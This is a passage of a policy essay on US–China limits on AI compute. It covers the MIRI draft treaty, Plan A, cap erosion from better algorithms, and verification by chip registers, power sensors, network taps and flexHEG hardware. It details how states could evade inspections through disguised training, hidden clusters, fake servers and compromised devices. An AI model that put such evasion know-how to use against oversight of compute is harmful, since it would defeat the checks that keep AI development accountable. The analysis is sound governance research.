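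The draft treats the United States and China equally but gives them more power than other states. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, where each has a veto. Any run above 10^22 FLOP also needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. This is close to the narrow veto that Aarne and Petrie describe, since each state could block the other's medium-sized runs. A French laboratory would need permission from both states, but France could not block American or Chinese runs unless it joined the council.

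An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same FLOP limits but divides control over them differently. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and makes most decisions by majority vote. Adopting this council in the later version would keep the same cap on AI but end the two leaders' control over exceptions and revisions.

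States that stayed out would fall further behind, because the draft would deny them AI chips and chip-making equipment that could lead to unsupervised superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because they estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up with them, probably within a couple of years.

### A ceiling that both states raise together

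The second proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI would still advance a long way in those ten years, although Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced Plan A as a plan to slow everything down.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a deal that begins with a temporary halt to all new training runs. Each country declares its computing infrastructure while the governments negotiate. They also take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the group behind it expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips.

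Companies then resume training under a common ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies must publish their algorithms and training methods and give others access to their models, but they can keep private the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the governments pause again. They use those systems to study how to make more powerful AI safe, and they can extend the pause for as long as that work takes.

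Alexander calls the result "an enforced tie" that would favour China, since China is losing the race. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, says in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute, some of which the deal would lock in. He describes giving up the algorithmic lead as a serious concession to China and locking in some of the compute lead as a concession in return, and he is open to different terms.

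The American lead in compute would survive, but as a much smaller ratio. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation, the scenario gives the United States 80% of the world's compute before the deal, China 8% and all other countries 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. Over the same period, total compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the world starts with 100 units, the scenario implies these holdings:

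| | United States | China | Other countries | US–China ratio | US–China gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80 | 8 | 12 | 10:1 | 72 |
| 2040 | 350,000 | 200,000 | 450,000 | 1.75:1 | 150,000 |

The ratio falls by more than four-fifths while the gap in units grows about 2,000-fold. Whether the ratio or the gap matters more depends on how compute turns into power. If two states' AI systems work directly against each other, as in a cyber conflict, the ratio is probably the better guide. If some fixed amount of extra compute were enough to find every submarine or design a disabling weapon, the state with more compute could have a decisive advantage even if the ratio were small.

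Forethought worries about the ratio because, if the deal collapsed and both sides kept their data centres, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race that followed. China also has an industrial advantage. Forethought would prefer a version that preserves more of the present balance between the two sides, which would bring Plan A closer to a balance-of-power guarantee. It still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

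How the governments would set the cap is less clear. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the scenario's rule, which bans training practices that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider unsafe. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

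The critique's objection is that an agreement is supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure. The objection is even more serious for a relative limit, because a state with more influence could push for bans on whatever its rival does best. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation, and invited critics to propose a better one.

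### Restraining mainly the leader

Both proposals impose the same duties on the United States and China, although most of the chips involved are American. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart sketch an openly one-sided arrangement, in which China mainly monitors the United States because the United States has about 80% of the chips. By Plan A's figures, inspectors would cover 80% of the world's compute if they accounted for every American chip, and only another 8% if they also accounted for every Chinese one. Equal rules can also have unequal effects, as when the one-third limit on tanks in Europe restrained only the Soviet Union.

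One-sided monitoring would be simpler to set up, and China would have to reveal fewer secrets. But it would not work for long if China kept training larger models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. After that, the United States, as the monitored state, would be at risk of domination.

Kokotajlo is more optimistic about the United States moving first. He now favours domestic limits followed by an invitation to China to match them. He argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. In Gan's model of catching up, the follower also slows down as it runs out of discoveries to copy.

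A one-sided agreement could therefore give the two states time to negotiate a mutual one. The one-sided agreement would need a trigger for extending the limits to China, such as a date or a Chinese share of world compute. In Plan A's scenario that share rises from 8% to 20%, so a monitoring arrangement designed for 8% would be badly out of date by the time the share reached 20%.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

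A limit on FLOP gets weaker every year that algorithms improve. If the cap is C and developers get r times as much out of each operation every year, then after t years a run at the cap does the work that would have taken

C × rᵗ

operations at the start. If efficiency doubles every year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP does the work of 8 × 10^24 after three years.

Scher and colleagues use a faster rate, citing a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, training at the cap could produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Most of the models that the original figure would have banned used less than that.

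| Years | Work done by a 10^24 cap, efficiency doubling yearly | Work done by a 10^24 cap, efficiency tripling yearly | Cap needed to stand still, efficiency tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 4 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

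To keep the ban equally strict, the parties would have to lower its threshold to 10^22 FLOP, the level where monitoring now begins, within a little over four years. Within two years, they would also have to cut the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two. MIRI says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would reach ordinary home computers in roughly three and a half to five years.

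The true rate is uncertain. The estimate describes past progress, so it does not capture any recent speed-up from AI systems doing AI research. The average also hides jumps such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Ho and colleagues credit it with a 7.2-fold saving, nearly two years of progress at the average rate. An inspector could plan for a steady tripling each year but might get no warning of another jump like that.

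As algorithms improve, caps erode and AI becomes more dangerous, but the gap between states widens only if their algorithms improve at different rates. If two states start with equal efficiency under identical caps, and one's efficiency triples every year while the other's doubles, the first leads by 3.4 to 1 after three years.

MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and would allow training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. Plan A would instead make companies publish what they find. Publication prevents projects that follow the rules from gaining a lead through secret methods, but it also gives those methods to projects that break the rules.

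A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers could discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. But a covert project could still use a technique that was banned after publication, so these attempts would address the concern only if regulators discouraged the most dangerous lines of research before they succeeded.

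Forethought suggests steering developers towards algorithms that work well only with a lot of compute. A small secret project would gain little from them. They would also weaken a cap on training runs more slowly than other algorithms, since a run at the cap would be too small to get their full benefit. But they would most help the states with the most chips, which is a drawback for a relative limit.

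### Choosing what to cap

MIRI's draft lets existing chips keep running under supervision, and Plan A has governments build far more while holding down capability. Neither proposal relies on a fixed limit on each state's total compute, which leaves both sides with a great deal of unused potential. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an uncontrolled burst of AI research about five times faster, so by 2033 a breakdown of the deal could set off a burst 25 times faster than the one the deal had prevented.

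To avoid this, Forethought leans towards a freeze on new data centres and chip factories at first, with slow progress in software. States could add compute later if needed, but it would be very hard to persuade them to destroy valuable data centres. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up from the AI Futures Project, concedes that a version based mainly on limiting compute would be easier to enforce. A commenter on the original announcement guesses that heavy restrictions on compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but offers no calculation.

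This approach has two drawbacks. First, new algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and Forethought concedes that making models larger is probably safer than making them cleverer, because developers can keep a large model's reasoning in readable language. Second, although a freeze would be safer if the agreement collapsed, while it lasted it would preserve the 10:1 American lead in compute that Plan A's construction programme reduces to 1.75:1.

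Plan A's ceiling on capability comes closer to limiting what governments fear. MIRI's objection that nobody can predict a model's abilities before training is weaker here, because auditors could test models during training and see the methods used to build them. But the ceiling would not limit how many copies of a model each country could run, and in Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States could run 1.75 times as many as China.

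The AI Futures Project also recommends one strictly relative cap, though it applies within countries. Its list of policies to adopt before any deal includes limiting the gap between the models AI companies use internally and those they offer the public. This would restrain company insiders, whom a treaty between states would miss. The list also suggests requiring companies to use, for example, at least 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research. If this rule applied to both countries' entire stocks of compute, the United States would have 16 units for research and China 1.6, the same 10:1 ratio as before.

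Limits on economic or military growth address the consequences of AI more directly. Alexander warns that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would pull ahead by a factor of nine in ten years. Plan A confines AI-driven growth to monitored economic zones and limits each country to one doubling a year, using tradable permits for compute. If both economies grew at the limit, their relative size would stay the same, but if one doubled every year and the other grew by 50%, the first would gain on the second by a factor of about 18 in ten years without breaking the rule.

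Such limits matter because states with equal AI could still differ in power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists many products in which China leads the United States, including industrial robots, mid-range drones and electricity. If an agreement equalised only AI, China's industrial lead could make it the stronger side.

| What the parties cap | Example | How one party could still gain |
|---|---|---|
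| Compute in a training run | MIRI's 10^24 FLOP | Better algorithms, more copies of a model |
| Total data-centre compute | The freeze that Forethought prefers | Better algorithms |
| Tested capability | Plan A's rising ceiling | More copies, models hidden from testers |
| Economic or military growth | Plan A's one doubling a year | Cyberattacks, better strategy |

Better algorithms and more copies each appear twice in the last column. A cap on total compute together with a cap on capability would cover both, if inspectors could find hidden models.

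### Four rules applied to the same chips

After the parties choose what to count, they still have to decide how to divide it. Suppose they cap total compute and start from Plan A's figures of 80 units for the United States, 8 for China and 12 for all other countries. For simplicity, treat the other countries as one party. The three populations are about 350 million, 1.4 billion and 6.5 billion. The table shows the smallest changes that would satisfy each of four rules, first if parties can only scrap chips and then if they can only build them. It lists holdings in the order United States, China, others.

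| Rule | Scrapping only | Total | Building only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No party has more than 20 units | 20, 8, 12 | 40 | Impossible | – |
| The United States has at most twice China's compute | 16, 8, 12 | 36 | 80, 40, 12 | 132 |
| Everyone has equal compute per person | 0.6, 2.6, 12 | 15 | 80, 320, 1,486 | 1,886 |
| No party has more than half of all compute | 20, 8, 12 | 40 | 80 for the United States, 80 for the rest together | 160 |

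The same rule can greatly reduce or increase the amount of AI in the world, depending on how the parties comply. Without redistribution, equal compute per person would require scrapping 85% of the world's chips or building almost 18 times as many again. The parties could instead redistribute the existing 100 units, but American negotiators would have to give away 95% of their country's compute, leaving the United States with 4 units, China with 17 and the others with 79.

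The ceiling of 20 units and the half-share rule have the same result at first, but differ as other countries build more. If China and the other countries each build up to 20 units, the ceiling keeps the United States at 20, while the half-share rule would let it return to 40, twice as much as China. Because its rivals' construction would raise its own limit under the half-share rule, the United States might have a reason to encourage it.

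The 2:1 ratio protects only China. If China builds up to 40 units, the other countries' share of world compute falls from 12% to 9% even though they have lost no chips. The half-share rule, like the one-third rule for tanks, does not stop allies from pooling what they have. After scrapping, if all the other countries sided with the United States, the group would have 32 units to China's 8.

Plan A's projected holdings for 2040 would meet the 2:1 ratio and the half-share rule but would break the per-person rule by a wide margin. The average American would have 7 times as much compute as the average person in China and over 14 times as much as the average person elsewhere.

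## Checking that the limits are kept

Under an agreement that limits compute, inspectors would need to find all the chips and confirm that the owners of declared chips use them as they say they do. Arms control specialists call these two checks completeness and correctness. Verifying a ratio between two states' total stocks depends mostly on completeness. Verifying a cap on training runs or on capabilities requires both, because inspectors who know where every chip is may still not know what the chips are computing.

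No single check does either job, so most proposals combine several. The table starts at the factory and ends inside the chip's own housing.

| Check | What it can show | What the other side learns | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of chip plants | How many AI chips leave each plant | Production volumes | Possible now, given access |
| Registers and shipping documents | Who bought each chip | Orders and customers | In use for export controls, but weak |
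| Signal-delay checks | Roughly where a connected chip is | Approximate locations | Rudimentary prototype |
| On-site inspection | Which chips a site holds | Layout and equipment | Possible now |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Only what is visible from above | In use, unreliable below about 10 MW |
| Electricity data | Heavy loads that never switch off | Customers' power use | In use against power theft |
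| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | Anything the informant knows | Possible now |
| Power sensors | Whether declared chips are training a model | The pattern of power use | Test on one chip, simulations of whole sites |
| Network taps and repeated computations | Whether a site's records are true | Fingerprints of the data | Design |
| flexHEG processors | Agreed facts about a computation | Only those facts | Design |

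### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easiest to count where they are made. TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips, according to the notes to a draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It. ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that such plants need, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Monitors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits designed for multiplying matrices.

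The notes suggest monitoring memory, logic chips and the later stages of packaging, testing and server assembly first. Monitors could then check the counts from different stages against each other. For example, if each AI chip needs six stacks of memory and the memory makers ship six million stacks, monitors should find about a million finished chips.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that plants for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today, and will probably remain so for some years. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants that exist. But monitors would need access to plants in China as well as Taiwan, since Chinese firms make AI chips too.

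After production, each chip would need an entry in a register. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list an international chip registry as a policy option. They argue that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical objects that can be counted and withheld.

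In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess checks the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They rate shipping documents as unintrusive but not very effective, because people can forge them and chips often pass through several resellers. They rate random return requests much higher. An official would pick serial numbers from the register and give the owners, say, 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. The burden would be small, since data centres already swap out faulty chips. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of the advanced chips each year.

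Random requests work well when a fair number of chips are missing. If 2% of the registered chips had gone elsewhere, 150 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. However, no government uses the method for export controls yet, and a treaty version would need a collection point that both sides trust.

A cheaper way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 500 km of the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because networks add delays too. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for H100s, and Nvidia is developing one that will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate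 that the server network would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. The check works only while the chip is installed and connected, and only if nobody has extracted its key.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The checks would help enforce export controls, but a treaty could later use the same technology.

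### Inspecting declared sites

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the register, photograph the racks and review inventory records. The main drawback is the labour, which makes visits expensive. Visits also show only what is there on the day.

Inspectors need to check more than serial numbers. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and the allegations include deceiving inspectors with non-working servers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment runs and check the identity of the people who show them round. A stronger test would use a powered-on chip's built-in cryptographic key to verify the chip's identity.

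Cameras could cover the time between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses cameras in sealed housings that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video below a visit because AI can now generate convincing live footage. They propose having the auditor ask staff to perform unscripted actions during a live session, or combining cameras with laser scanners that detect movement.

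Scher and colleagues propose moving most AI chips into monitored facilities. Large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned. They think governments could locate these large data centres within days or weeks, but that building enough monitored space for the other chips could take longer. A site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide. Monitoring gets harder as owners are allowed to keep fewer unmonitored chips.

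The arms treaties showed that the more thorough an inspection is, the more it exposes. To check a limit on total compute, inspectors might only need to count chips and confirm their type, without access to any code. Checking what the chips do is more intrusive. The most demanding level of AI auditing in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sampled hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Its proposers consider it not yet feasible.

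The history of nuclear inspections also shows the risk of relying on declared sites. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme through its routine visits. The agency then began to use a much wider range of information about each state.

### Looking for undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden capacity the hardest part of verification. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though this doesn't establish where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Plan A's backers expect 98.5% of chips to be located, which would still leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million unlocated.

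These existing stocks are, in principle, a one-off problem, because once governments track all new chips, nobody can add to a hidden stock through normal sales. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' records and expect high coverage, because a few multinational companies hold most data-centre chips. They concede that it would be very difficult to prove that no secret government data centre exists, since a government may be able to make companies falsify their records. Smuggling makes the census harder, because a chip may not be in the country where its last known owner is based.

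Satellites are good at detecting large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection if their owners tried to hide them. They base the 10-megawatt threshold on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

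Electricity data can reveal smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) looked for clusters of 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Parshall finds that a cluster on its own meter would almost always stand out, because few businesses have such a constant load.

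There is a good precedent for detecting AI chips by their electricity use. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that a typical site drew 20–40 kilowatts, about the same as 16 H100s.

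A meter cannot single out a small cluster on the premises of a much larger user, so inspectors would have to visit some sites at random. If m secret clusters are spread among N possible sites and inspectors visit n of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵐ.

Parshall estimates that a covert run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 clusters of 16 chips to finish within two years, and that 235,000 American sites are large enough to hold one. If inspectors made 5,400 visits over those two years and found any cluster present at each site they visited, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

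| Size of the covert run | Clusters of 16 H100s | Visits a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

Large secret runs are therefore much easier to find than small ones. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is lower than any figure in the table, and a 16-chip cluster running at the speed Parshall assumes could reach it in about two and a half years. Inspectors visiting sites at random have almost no chance of finding one site among 235,000.

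The bigger problem for a treaty is that Parshall assumes inspectors can trust the electricity data. That is reasonable when a government is looking for private offenders at home, but a government suspected of breaking the treaty may control the utility that supplies the data. Parshall also leaves out power that never passes through the grid.

Other governments would then depend more on their intelligence services. Aarne and Petrie expect these services to study satellite images for unexplained buildings, investigate possible front companies and notice when AI researchers suddenly change their behaviour. National agencies have done similar work for the IAEA by identifying undeclared nuclear sites. IFP, an American policy institute, recommended in August 2026 that US agencies start tracking foreign stocks of compute, because an agreement might come before better technology is ready. Governments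 can gather intelligence without consent, but they may be unable to share the evidence without exposing its source.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could also reveal secret sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think these methods are likely to be effective and note that they have strong precedent. They are more useful when more people know about a site. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster needs about one hands-on repair a year, so a network of 130 clusters would keep at least one or two technicians busy. Electricians and building staff might also notice the installation. People who fear their own government are less likely to come forward, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance.

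### Consumer chips and distributed training

Home computers and phones together have a great deal of computing power, and no inspector could visit them all. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them, as long as governments watched for bulk purchases. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A state could hardly use that many in secret. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, Plan A would consider requiring permits or redesigning the devices to make them useless for training.

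Distributed training is a more serious concern. Normally the chips in a run exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one building. In distributed training, each site works on its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their progress from time to time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful distributed run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Parshall estimates, using a simulator, that 130 small sites could perform 10^26 FLOP, but nobody knows the true overhead at that size. Even so, Scher and Thiergart already considered the risk serious enough in 2024 to suggest monitoring even fairly small data centres.

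A relative limit on total compute would apply to all of a state's chips, whether they were in one building or spread across the country. Distributed training mainly weakens limits on single training runs, although it also makes a complete count of chips harder because there are more places to search.

### Showing what a chip did

Training leaves a pattern in a chip's power use. The chips in a training run compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Power draw is less regular when chips answer users' requests.

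*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm at a site's main power meter. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of those runs within a day. In small-scale training, that disguise also made the operator use 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. All the power data was simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the detector.

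A test on real hardware followed in November. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The software learned only the current patterns of permitted work, in this case idling and running a model, and flagged anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

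Kimpson compares this with two other experiments from 2026, in which software learned from examples of training as well as permitted work. The software reached 97% accuracy in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment and 98% in Rahman and Tajdari's, but did much worse against some disguises that were not in its examples. Kimpson's method needs no examples of training, but it relies on a recording of only permitted work. When Kimpson added training to that recording, the monitor missed hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to control how the recording is made.

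The test used one chip running a very small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. False alarms would also be a problem at scale. If 100,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour and would have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

Power use can't reveal everything a relative limit might cover. The feedback loop in AI research runs partly on inference, because the AI systems that write code and plan experiments are models that have already been trained. A power sensor might give similar readings for a thousand copies of a model doing AI research and a thousand copies answering customers.

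To tell those apart, inspectors need evidence about the content. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would turn the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal it. The inspectors would keep the hashes while the operator kept the data. Later, the inspectors would pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and check the result.

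If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there is. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other has made, because the operator can watch every hash that leaves the site. No one has built a prototype yet, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design would make it very hard to get the results of a secret computation out through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the computation itself, and other inspectors would have to make sure that there were no unmonitored cables.

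Repeating a computation also requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve. They suggest a simpler alternative, which is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and a slow link to the outside, enough for sending text to users but not for joining a large training run. This requires physical access and monitoring, but no access to code.

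### How flexHEG hardware would work

A flexHEG would move part of the inspection into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

1. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world, where it can read the data and instructions that go in and out.
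2. It records the facts that an agreement requires, such as the number of operations in a training run, and signs them with a secret key.
3. Guarantee processors on many chips combine their records into a single claim, for example that a model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train.
4. The other state checks the signature. It learns that the claim is true, but not the exact figure or how the model works.
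5. The enclosure surrounds both processors and the memory. If it detects tampering, it erases the secret key, so the device can no longer sign anything. It could also destroy the AI chip.

This setup can either verify compliance or enforce it. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. With verification only, an owner could still carry out a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the hardware would not certify that the run stayed under the cap, and other states would have to decide how to respond. With enforcement, the chips would stop at the cap. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the hardware could require a software update about every three months and stop working without it, which would let the parties change the rules.

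Enforcing limits through hardware requires stronger security than verifying them, because a state might gain a great deal by disabling the hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each future AI chip, which would not affect chips already in use. A state would also have to accept that others might be able to switch off much of its AI, whereas verification leaves it in control of its own chips.

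Rival states would need to trust the same design. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial security chips are unlikely to be good enough, because their makers built them in a hurry and for lower stakes. They discuss two alternatives. In the first, rivals would design a new system together and publish it with a justification for every choice, which would make it hard to hide a weakness. In the second, each bloc would make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc could exploit a secret flaw in its own.

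Each bloc could build the enclosures that protect its rival's chips, or each device could have one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie think using two sets of security hardware might raise the overhead from, for instance, 5% to 10% of a chip's cost.

A sound design doesn't help if the factory builds something different, so Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each bloc on site, cameras, independent tests of every guarantee processor, and random assignment of devices to testers and customers. Inspectors would also take apart a small random sample of finished devices and compare them with the published design.

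Suppose that they sample one device in 1,000 and that a batch of 1,000 compromised devices has passed every other check. Each compromised device has a 99.9% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of catching the batch is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

| Compromised devices | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
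| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises any compromised device it examines. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 falls to 39%. Sampling suits limits on total compute, since a state would have to compromise a very large number of devices to change its total much. It is much weaker against model theft, for which Aarne and Petrie say one compromised device may be enough.

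None of this hardware is ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In August 2026, IFP reported that most of the promising verification technologies were still not working prototypes, and that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world worked in the field. It called for a pilot data centre with complete verification, and for contests in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected. Until such tests take place, it is hard to know how well any of these systems would withstand a determined state.

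### Errors in a measured ratio

To check an absolute limit, inspectors only have to establish that a state has not exceeded it. To check a limit on the ratio between two sides, they have to know both sides' totals, and an error in either total changes the ratio they calculate.

Suppose a treaty allows the first state at most twice as many chips as the second. The first declares 4 million and the second 2 million, so they appear to be exactly at the limit. The table shows the true ratio if the declarations are wrong.

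| What the declarations get wrong | First state's chips (millions) | Second state's chips (millions) | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2:1 |
| The first state has 1 million undeclared chips | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.5:1 |
| The second state has 1 million undeclared chips | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.33:1 |
| Each has 1 million undeclared chips | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.67:1 |
| The first state has 100,000 undeclared chips | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.05:1 |
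| Smugglers moved 300,000 chips from the first state to the second | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.61:1 |

A million undeclared chips is about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think might be unaccounted for worldwide, so the second and third rows are close to the worst case today. Hiding a million chips has a bigger effect on the smaller side, because it is a quarter of the first state's declared stock but half of the second's. Smuggling chips from one state to the other distorts the comparison twice, since it makes one total too high and the other too low.

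Under the ratio, the second state's undeclared chips could make the first state give up chips unnecessarily, whereas they would not affect its compliance with a ceiling of 4.5 million chips each. As with test scores, the weaker state gains by looking weak, a motive it would not have under a ceiling well above its stock. Under the ratio, inspectors would therefore have to search the weaker state as thoroughly as the stronger one, which rules out the simpler arrangement in which China mainly monitors the United States.

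Small errors also add up. If each count could be 5% too high or too low, a measured ratio of 2:1 could mean a true ratio anywhere from 1.81:1 to 2.21:1. Under a 2:1 limit, inspectors could be sure of compliance only at a measured ratio of 1.81:1 or less, and sure of a breach only above 2.21:1. Timing could cause an even larger error. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a count that is one month older than the other misses 12% growth.

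The rate used to convert chips into a common unit affects the count of every chip on one side. If the second state's 2 million chips each equal half an H100, it has 1 million H100-equivalents, and a rival with 2 million H100s has a 2:1 advantage. If they each equal 0.7 of an H100, it has 1.4 million, and the ratio falls to 1.43:1, even though no chips are hidden in either case. More thorough inspections can't settle which rate to use, so the treaty would have to fix one for each type of chip.

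A ratio between total stocks is in one respect easier to verify than a strict ban. A secret site with 100,000 chips would change the ratio in the example by only 2.5%, while MIRI's draft would make 17 undeclared H100s in one place a violation. Inspectors checking the ratio could concentrate on counting large holdings accurately and worry less about small sites. That would be reasonable only if 100,000 secret chips could not produce anything decisive on their own.

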